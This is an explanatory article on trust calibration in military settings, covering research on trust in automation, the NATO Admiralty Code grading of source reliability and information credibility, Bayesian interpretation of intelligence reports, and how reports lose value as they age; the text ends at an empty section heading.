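# How military operators decide how far to trust sources, teammates and machines

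## What calibrated trust means for a military operator

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts someone or something and how well that person or thing performs. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea largely for factory controllers, autopilots and other automation. It matters to armed forces because operators spend much of their time acting on information they cannot check, whether it comes from strangers, colleagues or machines.

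Suppose an air-defence operator is watching one unidentified track. The radar's software has classified it as a hostile aircraft. A colleague at the next battery calls and says it is a friendly jet returning with a dead radio. An hour ago, intelligence staff warned that the enemy would fly cheap decoys along this route tonight. These reports cannot all be right, and the operator has perhaps a minute to decide how far to trust each one.

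The message comes from a source, someone outside the team whom the operator has probably never met and cannot question, and it describes the situation an hour ago. The colleague is a human teammate. The operator can ask how the colleague knows, hear hesitation in the answer, and recall how the colleague performed in the last exercise. The classification comes from an automated aid, a machine that detects, classifies or recommends while a person decides. The aid may give no reasons, but unlike the colleague, it may have been tested on thousands of tracks.

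Trust is the operator's expectation that a source, colleague or aid will perform as needed when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Reliance is what the operator then does, such as firing on the classification, calling the colleague back or ignoring the message. Trustworthiness is how well each actually performs in tonight's conditions. Calibration compares trust with trustworthiness, so assessing it requires independent evidence of how the system performs as well as evidence about the operator. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes this point about its own survey data.

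*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust still dominates the field, distinguishes trust from reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Often they do not, as when an operator trusts an aid and means to use it but does not have time to switch it on.

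### Why more trust is not the aim

Defence programmes often set out to raise trust. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) looked at American military research on autonomy and found few programmes that directly studied trust between people and machines. Most of the effort went into technical features, such as transparency and reliability, meant to build trust into the system. Better machines help, but an operator who comes to trust a poor aid more is worse off.

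Lee and See give cases of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a briefing on pilots who supervise a machine in simulated dogfights, Taylor (2022) concludes that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the user to trust the system less, an idea engineers tend to resist.

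A trusting disposition is also different from overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, at least when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is a single surprising result, which they treat as a lead to follow up, but it suggests that screening out trusting recruits would be a poor way to get calibrated operators.

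Operators also need to adjust their trust to differences in reliability. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely they do this. An operator who trusts an aid that is right 95% of the time about as much as one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity means trusting the parts of a system separately. The air-defence software might follow a track almost perfectly and still confuse decoys with bombers, in which case the operator should accept the position and check the label. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust when conditions change, as when heavy rain or jamming sets in, rather than waiting for the long-run record to change.

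### What trust rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the standard account of trust between people. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party, and traces it to three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the truster, beyond self-interest. Integrity is adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable. The model also includes the truster's own propensity to trust, which counts most before there is any information about the other party.

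A person can have some of these qualities and lack others. In their example, a would-be mentor may be honest and highly capable but have no attachment to the junior employee, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. A well-meaning mentor who lacks ability could do real damage. Similarly, the colleague at the next battery may be loyal and truthful but bad at recognising aircraft.

Lee and See apply the scheme to machines. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

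| What the operator wants to know | About a colleague | About an automated aid |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the work? | Ability: can this person recognise aircraft? | Performance: how often has it classified such tracks correctly? |
| Is the way of working sound? | Integrity: does this person report only what they saw? | Process: does its method hold up under jamming? |
| Does it serve the operator's ends? | Benevolence: does this person care what happens to the battery? | Purpose: did the designers build it for decoys as well as aircraft? |

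The parallel is weakest in the bottom row, because goodwill is central to trust between people and a machine has none. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. But a colleague, unlike the classification program, also knows that the operator is depending on them and may take more care for that reason.

For a distant source, it is better to ask two older questions, whether the source has expertise and whether the source has a motive to lie. Mayer and colleagues trace these questions to the Yale studies of persuasion in the 1950s, which found that credibility depended on both factors. An operator who has never met the source may have little evidence on either.

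Often the operator has not met the teammate either, and trusts the teammate's role instead. Lee and See note that people trust an engineer because of the training and regulation behind the title, regardless of what they know about the individual. Ranks and qualifications provide the same basis for trust in a military unit. This trust forms quickly, but it can collapse when a situation differs from the normal one the role was made for.

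### Overtrust and undertrust as inequalities

The plain definition of overtrust is that the operator's estimate of the machine is higher than its real performance. Researchers have trouble using it, because they cannot read the estimate off directly. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, got round this by bringing in the operator's own skill. Let M be the chance that the machine does the task correctly and H the chance that the human does. Let m and h be the operator's estimates of those two chances. Then:

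Overtrust: m > h, while M < H.

Undertrust: m < h, while M > H.

An operator overtrusts a machine when they believe it is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse. The operator's choice is evidence about the first half of each line, since handing over the task suggests m > h. Testing both the machine and the operator gives the second half.

Their experiment measured both. In it, 116 people recruited online flew a simulated drone along a road and chose, at each checkpoint, whether to let the drone look for potholes or to inspect the picture themselves. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time and people working by hand about 81%. When a thunderstorm began, the drone's accuracy fell to 50%, while people scored about 86%. The 28 participants who got no warning cues still left 78% of the inspections to the drone, compared with 85% before the storm, a difference too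 small to distinguish from chance. This was overtrust, because every hundred inspections left to the drone in the storm produced about 36 fewer correct answers than a hundred done by hand.

The same figures also show the opposite error, although the experimenters did not set out to test it. In good weather, that group did 15% of inspections by hand. Judged by the averages, each of those choices was undertrust, since working by hand gave about nine fewer correct answers per hundred inspections.

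Trust must also change with conditions. If half the days were stormy, the drone would be right 70% of the time overall. An operator who always trusted it at 70% would match its long-run record but trust it too much on stormy days and too little on clear ones. If they had a fair idea of their own skill, they would inspect everything by hand and lose the benefit of the drone on clear days.

The inequalities don't cover misjudgments that leave the operator's choice unchanged. An operator who thinks a 90% machine is infallible is handing over the right tasks for now, but will be unprepared when bad weather makes the machine less reliable. The inequalities also leave out workload. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying H by a factor for how willing the person is to do the task by hand. If that factor is one half for an operator with ten other tracks to watch, the 86% in the storm becomes 43%,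 and leaving the task to a 50% machine no longer counts as overtrust.

Someone also has to know M and H. Taylor's team tried to show pilots a running estimate of the machine's chance of winning the dogfight, but found it hard to compute. H gets less attention. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of them serving American officers, argue that forces should monitor operators' performance as well as the AI's, much as air forces already evaluate their aircrew continuously.

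### Measuring trust and reliance

The most common way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogues questionnaires with between one and forty items. It also reports that custom scales that nobody had validated were more common than any other measure. Questionnaires are easy to administer, but they either interrupt the task or come after it and depend on memory. Many scales also mix trust as an attitude with trust as an intention to act, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

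Researchers can instead watch what people do. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the operator's decision matches the advice. This can easily mislead, because if an operator and an aid are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, and err independently, they will agree in 82% of cases even if the operator never looks at the aid. Some experimenters therefore ask for a decision first, then show the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines the switch rate as the share of those cases in which the person adopts the machine's answer.

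When an operator's answer is a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, the weight of advice, as (B − A) / (R − A), where A is the first estimate, R the recommendation and B the revised estimate. An operator who estimates that a target is 40 km away, hears 60 from the aid and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. This is also the typical average in such studies, but people can produce the same average by ignoring the advice seven times in ten and adopting it fully the other three. Researchers also measure how often operators delegate a task, take back control, or stop to verify.

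How much people say they trust a source or machine is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to approaching an expert. Kohn and colleagues point out that a busy operator may also go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare, which an observer would record as trust. High risk instead pushes operators to rely on themselves.

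*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that score reliance case by case. They count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This is a stricter test than the inequalities above. An operator who sensibly follows an aid that is right 90% of the time is well calibrated on average, but still over-relies in the one case in ten where it is wrong. Operators can do better only if those cases look different from the rest. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about trained crews, who may recognise such cases.

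### What is particular to military work

In war, an enemy looks for a machine's faults and chooses when to trigger them, whereas most of this research assumes that faults arise independently of the user's interests. Konaev and colleagues describe the military setting as adversarial, uncertain and lethal, and warn that opponents can corrupt the data from which a system learns or tamper with its inputs. In a well-known demonstration, pixel changes invisible to people made an image-recognition program classify a turtle as a gun. A good peacetime record is therefore weaker evidence of a machine's future reliability than the same record would be in a factory. The enemy can also try to influence teammates and intelligence sources.

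Feedback is also scarce and seldom arrives on time. The air-defence operator may never learn what the track was, particularly after holding fire. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how a lack of feedback affects calibration. People discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%. The participants had only five conversations each and nothing at stake, so the figures will not transfer to a crew, but the dependence on feedback probably will.

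Rank complicates both trust and its measurement. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they do not trust when a powerful superior will punish bad behaviour, so an operator who acts on an officer's word may only be obeying. They also distinguish trust from predictability. A superior who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but subordinates stop bringing bad news. A junior colleague with doubts about the friendly jet may withhold them for fear of that reaction, and the operator will then hear a report that sounds more certain than the colleague is.

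The consequences of an error also depend on its direction. Firing on the friendly jet and letting a bomber through are both lethal, but a simple percentage of correct answers gives both the same weight as a missed pothole. A 90% chance that the track is hostile may be enough to sound the alarm but far too low to launch a missile, so the same level of trust can justify one kind of reliance and not another. Michael Mayer (2023) argues in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that the risks of poor calibration rise as forces move from machines that analyse data to autonomous vehicles and weapons, and rise again with software that advises commanders.

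With only a minute, an operator who has doubts can make one check, perhaps a call back to the colleague. The sender of the hour-old message is out of reach, so the operator depends on a judgement that somebody else made earlier and attached to the message as a letter and a number.

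## How reports are graded for source and content

The letter and number on the decoy warning come from the Admiralty Code, or NATO system, which says every intelligence report should carry a letter for the source's record and a number for how likely the content is to be true. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO doctrine still includes it, according to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). Someone who handles the raw report assigns both grades. A later reader, often an analyst who had no part in the grading, has to use them to decide how far to believe the report.

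### The two scales

NATO's 2003 standard for intelligence reports, *STANAG 2511*, gives criteria for each grade. The letters rate source reliability:

| Letter | Label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried and trusted source |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with some doubt in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past, and worth some confidence |
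| D | Not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past and unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Never used before |

The numbers rate information credibility, which older American documents call accuracy:

| Number | Label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly from a different source than the existing information |
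| 2 | Probably true | Independence uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier information, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No known behaviour to compare it with |

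Suppose the decoy warning came from a clerk at an enemy airfield who has sent a dozen reports this year, most of them right. The intelligence officer gives the clerk a B. The warning fits the enemy's use of decoys on other routes this month, but no other source has confirmed it for tonight, so the officer gives the content a 3. The warning goes to the air-defence battery as B3.

If the officer also had an intercepted radio order about the decoys, the warning would be B1. If the enemy had just sent all its decoys to another front, the warning might be B4. The letter stays B in both cases because the clerk's record has not changed. *STANAG 2511* requires officers to judge the two grades independently, and gives the example of a usually reliable source whose information could be B2 or B6.

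The grading criteria are imprecise. Only D implies even a rough figure, since a source that is unreliable more often than not must be wrong at least half the time. C mixes how often the officer has used the source with how good the source is. On the number scale, 1 and 2 concern confirmation, while 3, 4 and 5 concern whether the report fits what the officer already believes. So the first accurate report that an enemy has changed tactics will probably be graded 4 or 5.

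A rating of 1 does not guarantee that a report is true. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asks whether a highly improbable report confirmed by a few sources deserves more belief than a report rated 2. The answer depends largely on whether the sources are independent, which is hard to establish when several reports pass through one system.

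### How officers assign the grades

In practice, officers seldom choose the letter and the number independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined the grades on spot reports, the short messages that units send up from the field, during an American Army exercise. As Samet recounts, fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had one of the six matched pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 and F6), and 74% had B2. Someone who assumed that every graded report was B2 would have been right about three times in four, so readers learned little from the grades that they could not have guessed.

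Matched grades can be correct. Samet notes that when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the best estimate of its truth is the source's record. Good sources should also send more true reports than bad ones, so some correlation is expected. But if the Army's criteria then were close to NATO's later ones, a fresh, unconfirmed report that fitted the pattern should have been graded 3 for content. A fast-moving exercise should then have produced many B3s, but they were at most a small share of the total.

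A follow-up by Baker and Mace compared officers' grades with the answers that instructors considered correct. Officers on an intelligence course differed from those answers about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow chart that led them through simple questions did not help. This suggests that credibility, the number, is much harder to grade than the source. The 37 captains in Samet's own study were almost evenly divided, however, with 18 saying the source was easier to rate and 19 the information.

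One explanation is that officers work out the number from the letter. Miron, Patten and Halpin found signs of this in *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (1978). According to Kelly and colleagues' summary, raters may use source reliability as a cue to credibility, but they do not use credibility as a cue to reliability. A B2 would then look like separate favourable judgements of the source and the content, when both rest on the source's record. When Samet asked the 37 captains whether they could truly make the two judgements independently, 24 said no.

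### How readers interpret the grades

Samet mainly wanted to know what the grades convey to a reader. The captains were about to finish a career course for military intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the code before the course. They did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart, with the Army's definitions available.

In one task, the captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps, and they had one report naming each camp. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as an A3 and a C1. Samet told the captains to assume that the grades were correct. They chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the better letter in most of the pairs in both sessions.

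Another task asked for the probability that a reported event would happen, for each combination of grades from A1 to E5. The averages were:

| Information credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

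One step down the number scale lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points on average, and one step down the letter scale by about 7. The captains gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a probability of 0.75, almost twice the 0.38 they gave an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5). The clerk's B3 would get about 0.67.

The captains disagreed widely around these averages. When they judged single grades, their figures for "fairly reliable" ran from 0.40 to 0.80, as did their figures for "possibly true". One captain therefore took a C to mean that a source was more likely wrong than right, while another took it to mean that the source was right four times out of five. An officer who writes C cannot know how the reader will interpret it.

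The captains agreed much more closely on how to rank the 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings. In earlier work that Samet describes, Meeland and Rhyne (1967) also found that collectors, analysts and users of intelligence closely agreed on how much more confidence one grade deserved than another. So the code should work reasonably well for deciding which of two reports to check first, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a track is likely enough to be hostile to fire on it.

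Individual readers are not entirely consistent either. The captains' answers changed little between sessions, but they were less consistent between Samet's choice task and his probability task. In a comparison cited by Kelly and colleagues, the probabilities a captain gave either tied or contradicted that captain's choice between the two camps in about a third of cases.

#### When the letter and the number conflict

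Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) reported that readers are less consistent when the grades for source and content conflict. They showed small groups of intelligence analysts some of the same grades twice and asked each time how likely the information was to be accurate. The two answers seemed to agree better for consistent grades such as A1 and E5 than for conflicting ones such as A5 and E1.

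Kelly and colleagues, who include three of those four researchers, have since found reason to doubt the result. They ran a similar test with 74 Canadian and British analysts, and then with 175 people from an online panel, most of whom had never seen the scales. The 2023 study used a measure of error that tends to be lower for answers near either end of the scale, where answers about A1 and E5 usually fall. Kelly and colleagues instead used a measure that mildly penalises such answers. On this measure, the analysts were most consistent when the grades conflicted moderately, as in A3, and least consistent when they matched. The non-experts also did best with moderate conflict, though only its advantage over strong conflict was statistically significant. When the team applied the new measure to the 2023 data, the advantage of matching grades disappeared there too.

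The new measure may have overcorrected. The team made a fairer comparison with the 2023 data, using only grades that drew answers near the middle of the scale. The average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the gap between C3 and E1 was significant. Conflict may well make readers a little less consistent, but the evidence is weak.

The same experiments show more clearly which grade matters more when the two conflict. Participants rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with given grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Overall, the letter and the number affected the ratings about equally. Analysts rated an E1 report as slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5, but their accuracy ratings did not differ reliably between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The letter had a larger effect than the number on trustworthiness ratings,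 and analysts rated the report with the better source as more trustworthy in all three comparisons.

Yet analysts' judgments of a report's accuracy consistently predicted whether they would use it, and their trustworthiness ratings added nothing reliable to the prediction. So an analyst may call a report trustworthy because of who sent it, but decide whether to rely on it based on how likely it seems to be right.

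Samet's captains gave much more weight to the number. Kelly and colleagues suggest this may be partly because he used a concrete report of an attack on a camp, while their own participants saw grades with no content attached. The labels may also have mattered. Samet's captains read a 1 as "confirmed by other sources", which means that there is more evidence. At least one question in the newer study called it "completely credible", which only repeats that the grade is high.

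### From a grade to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how likely the decoys are after the clerk's warning. It uses three figures: the probability before the report came in (the prior), how often the source reports the event when it is real, and how often the source reports it when it is not.

Say the enemy flies decoys on this route on 30% of nights, so the prior is 0.3. When decoys are coming, the clerk reports them 80% of the time. When they are not, the clerk reports them anyway 10% of the time, perhaps after misreading a loading list. Then:

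P(decoys | report) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

In an example of 100 nights, decoys fly on 30, and the clerk reports 24 of those. The clerk also raises 7 false alarms on the other 70 nights. That makes 31 warnings, of which 24, or about 77%, are right.

The same calculation can be done with odds. The prior odds are 3 to 7, and the reader multiplies them by 8 because the clerk is eight times as likely to send a warning when decoys are coming as when they are not. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the report should change the reader's mind.

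"Usually reliable" fixes neither of the clerk's two rates. Here are three sources who could all earn a B, with the same prior of 0.3:

| Source | Reports decoys when real | Reports decoys when not | Probability after a report | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 80% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| An alarmist | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| A cautious source | 40% | 2% | 0.90 | 0.21 |

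All three are right in most of the reports they send. But a warning from the cautious source should leave the operator almost certain that decoys are coming, while one from the alarmist leaves more than a one-in-three chance that none are. The absence of a report is also more informative from some sources than from others, though the code has no grade for it. If the clerk sends nothing, the operator can nearly rule out decoys, but if the cautious source sends nothing, there is still a one-in-five chance of them.

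A source's record also depends on the prior, or how common the event is. Suppose the clerk moves to an airfield from which decoys fly on only 5% of nights, and reports with the same skill as before. Only about 30% of the clerk's warnings will now be right, so the clerk's grade would fall from B to D. Until the grade is revised, an officer who still relies on the B will expect far too much of each warning.

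It is also unclear how a reader should use the number. An officer arrives at a 3 by comparing the report with the enemy's known behaviour, so the number already reflects some of the prior. An operator who knows the same behaviour and adjusts for it again counts it twice. The error is worse if the officer took the letter from the number, or the number from the letter, and the operator counts them as separate evidence. If the operator multiplied the odds by 8 for a B, and by 8 again for a 2 that the officer had copied from it, the second multiplication would raise the probability from 0.77 to 0.96 without any new information.

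#### What people do when they know the reliability

Even readers who know a source's exact reliability tend to use the figure wrongly. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave problems to 22 soldiers who had recently trained as image interpreters. The simplest version used two urns of a hundred balls, one with, say, 95 red and 5 blue and the other with the reverse. A coin toss decided which urn a ball came from, and an agent reported its colour. The soldiers were told how often the agent lied, and had to name the likelier urn and give the odds in its favour. Most problems used five draws instead of one.

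The soldiers almost always identified the more likely urn, choosing the other one only once in 1,320 of the five-draw problems. They had more trouble estimating the odds. Of the 21 soldiers whose odds Johnson analysed, 20 described the same basic method, which was to work out the odds as if the agent were truthful and then multiply them by the agent's reliability.

If an agent who never lies reports a single red ball, the odds in favour of the mostly red urn are 19 to 1. If the agent is 60% reliable, the soldiers' method gives 0.6 × 19, or 11.4 to 1. But the agent could also be lying about a blue ball, so the chance of a red report is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 for the mostly red urn and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41 for the mostly blue one. The correct odds are 0.59 to 0.41, or about 1.4 to 1.

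The method fails because it ignores the possibility that something other than the reported event happened. An agent who tells the truth half the time provides no information about the colour, yet multiplying by a half would still leave odds of 9.5 to 1. The error is largest when a poor source makes a report that would be strong evidence if true, such as an alarming tip from a doubtful informant.

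In Johnson's data, a second error partly hid this one. The soldiers generally gave odds that were too low when the agent was fully reliable, so multiplying those odds by the agent's reliability brought them closer to the right answer as reliability began to fall. As a result, the soldiers were too cautious about the best sources and generally too confident in the worst. Multiplying each soldier's own odds for a fully reliable agent by the actual agent's reliability accounted for an average of 67% of the variation in that soldier's answers, compared with 10.5% for Bayes' rule.

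Johnson suggested teaching readers how such problems work, giving them computer aids, and having them list what else might have happened that the source did not report. The experiment did not test these remedies, and its problems about balls in urns differ greatly from judgments about airfields. The soldiers also had an exact percentage for each source, whereas a reader of a B3 report has to guess it before making the same calculation.

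### Numbers in place of letters

Samet concluded that the Army should replace the separate grades for source and content with one number, the probability that the report is true. The grader would consider everything, including the source's record, other reports and the situation. Intelligence staff would still keep a running score for each source, but mainly to help manage collection. They would perhaps keep separate scores for different kinds of information, since a source might score well on aircraft but badly on troop movements.

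Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, list four advantages of numerical probabilities: staff can present them in charts and tables, they are more precise and compact than words, they direct attention to events that someone can later confirm, and they can be scored. If an officer gives 70% to a hundred reports and only fifty turn out to be true, the officer can learn from the score that the estimates were overconfident. An officer who graded the same reports "probably true" could argue that the words meant about fifty in a hundred.

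More recently, Irwin and Mandel (2019) also proposed numerical estimates of a report's accuracy, along with a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves when they evaluate information. The questions address a weakness of using estimates alone, since someone can give a number without having considered the right things.

Samet expected formidable problems with numerical probabilities, because they are only valid if about 70% of the reports marked 70% prove true. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. They were not grading intelligence reports, but there is little reason to expect report graders to be free of this bias. Friedman could measure the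 bias, which appeared to be correctable, only because the judgements were in a form that can be scored. Officers who write B2 may be just as overconfident, but their grades cannot be scored to check.

Many analysts still dislike numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reviews their reasons. Analysts find words easier to use, and words let them express doubt about the judgement itself. Canadian analysts have said that a figure is hard to calculate when the underlying knowledge is poor, and that it could mislead the reader. The last worry is partly justified, because 67% looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. But words can mislead too. The captains read "fairly reliable" as anything from 0.40 to 0.80, so at least some of them were misled, and they had no way of noticing.

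A better reason for keeping the code is that it shows whether the doubt is about the source or the content. In Samet's table, the captains gave an A4 report a probability of 0.55 and an E2 report 0.56, so a single scale would rate them almost the same. But an operator with time to check only one needs to tell them apart. The A4 comes from a trusted source saying something surprising, which could be the first sign of a new tactic and deserves an urgent second look. The E2 comes from an unreliable source saying roughly what everyone expected.

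The code can also express ignorance. An F or a 6 means that the officer had no basis for a judgement, whereas a 50% might mean either that or plenty of evenly balanced evidence. Samet saw these two grades as an easy way out of difficult judgements, and no doubt officers sometimes use them that way, but an honest 6 is still better than an invented percentage. The code is also practical, because two characters fit into any message and can be understood over a bad radio link, and allies already share the system. The argument that it overcomes language differences is weaker than it seems, because, as Samet notes, NATO analysts claimed the same for numbers.

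Most of the evidence against the code concerns the number scale, where officers disagreed with the school solution about half the time, while most of the case for keeping it concerns the letter. An officer could therefore keep the letter and replace the number with a probability. The clerk's warning would then go out as "B, 65%", and the officer could still use a 6 when there was no basis for a figure. Samet's captains might have accepted something like this. A small majority, 21 of 37, favoured a single scale, but when asked what form a scale should take, 18 wanted both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words.

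Other researchers would keep the grid and change its contents. Kelly and colleagues point to a scheme by Icard that sorts sources into honest, imprecise and dishonest, and content into true, indeterminate and false, with a description for each of the nine combinations. This would at least distinguish a clerk who misreads loading lists from one who is lying, which the grades B and D do not. Kelly and colleagues want future studies to compare the reliability and usefulness of such schemes with those of the existing code. The most important test for the battery would be whether operators make better decisions with one scheme than with another.

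None of these schemes accounts for delay unless someone adds a rating for timeliness. The intelligence officer rated the clerk's warning B3 an hour ago, based on what was known then, and the operator's screen still shows the same B3.

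## How operators allow for the age of information

The clerk's warning may be true when the clerk sends it and false by the time the operator reads it. Suppose the enemy calls off the decoys at dusk. B3 was the right grade when the officer gave it, but the letter and number stay the same after the enemy changes its plans.

Even a record with the best grade can be out of date. Suppose a trusted source reported years ago that a building was a barracks, and a second source confirmed it, so the record is graded A1. If the soldiers have since moved out and a clinic has moved in, the record stays A1 until somebody sends a new report.

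### When a report's age begins

Latency is the time between an observation and its use. The warning on the operator's screen looks an hour old, but it may have got there like this:

| Event | Time | Age at 21:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk reads the loading list at the airfield | 16:00 | 5 hours |
| The clerk sends the report | 18:00 | 3 hours |
| The intelligence officer grades it and enters it in the database | 20:00 | 1 hour |

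The enemy has had five hours, not one, to change the plan. Nobody can work out the time of observation from the other two times, so the message has to include it.

The gap can be far larger for records that staff keep for years. When someone copies an old record into a new database, the new entry gets that day's date, although nobody has looked at the building again. A reader who finds the same fact in both databases may also mistake the copy for confirmation.

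How much the age of information matters depends partly on who is using it. Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues note in *Discerning the Role Context Plays in the Value of Information* that information for a platoon or company loses its value within hours. A headquarters that plans months ahead can use some of the same reports for much longer.

### How quickly reports go out of date

It also depends on what the report describes. A simple way to express this is a half-life, the time after which there is an even chance that the reported fact has changed. If the fact is equally likely to change in every hour, then:

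P(still true) = 0.5^(age / half-life)

If a vehicle's position has a half-life of two hours, a six-hour-old report has been through three half-lives, so the chance that the vehicle is still there is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If a building's use has a half-life of ten years, a ten-year-old record has a 0.5 chance of still being right. The building record is therefore four times as likely to be right as the vehicle report, despite being thousands of times older.

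These figures assume that the report was true when it was made. Samet's captains gave a B3 report an average probability of 0.67 of being true. If the vehicle report was a B3, the chance that it was true then and is still true now would be 0.67 × 0.125, or about 0.08.

The clerk's warning ages differently. A vehicle that has left could be almost anywhere, so the chance of finding it at the old position falls towards zero. But the enemy flies decoys on this route on 30% of nights anyway, so as the warning ages, the operator should return to 0.3:

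P(decoys) = 0.3 + (0.77 − 0.3) × 0.5^(age / half-life)

Here 0.77 is the probability of decoys that Bayes' rule gave for a fresh report from the clerk. If the enemy's plans have a half-life of five hours, an operator who thinks the warning is one hour old will put the chance of decoys at 0.71, while one who knows it is five hours old will put it at 0.54.

The half-lives in these examples are invented, and a real one would have to come from records of how often such facts change. The assumption of a steady rate of change will often be wrong too. A tank company that has stopped to refuel will stay until it has finished and then leave. Buildings may keep the same use for decades and then change use within a week when a war begins, which is when targeting staff most need the records.

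Even so, the formula helps staff decide when to check a record again. If they want at least a 95% chance that a record is still true, they can wait about 7% of its half-life before rechecking it. That is about nine minutes for the vehicle and nine months for the building. Long lists need particular care. If staff last checked 1,000 buildings two years ago, each entry has an 87% chance of still being right, so about 130 of them will probably be wrong. An officer who samples ten entries has a one-in-four chance of finding no errors.

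A map can show how uncertainty about a vehicle's location grows after a sighting. Ceralde's *Red Zones* proposes that command systems draw an enemy vehicle's possible locations as an area of probability instead of a single fixed symbol, which does not show this growth. A vehicle that can travel at 30 km/h in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres ten minutes after a sighting, and about 2,800 square kilometres after an hour.

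### The value-of-information system

Military doctrine does not explain how to combine the letter with the number, or how to allow for a report's age. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and Towson University built a system to do both, scoring each report's "value of information" so that analysts can read the most useful ones first. The volume of reports makes this useful. Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues, in *Knowledge Elicitation to Prototype the Value of Information*, cite an estimate that a battalion receives 56,000 reports an hour.

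In *Comparison of Fuzzy Membership Functions for Value of Information Determination*, Miao, Hammell and colleagues take the value of information to mean its practical importance to the person receiving it, which is different from the probability that it is true. For example, a doubtful report of a bomb on tomorrow's route can be more valuable than a certain report about a distant border.

#### How the researchers elicited the rules

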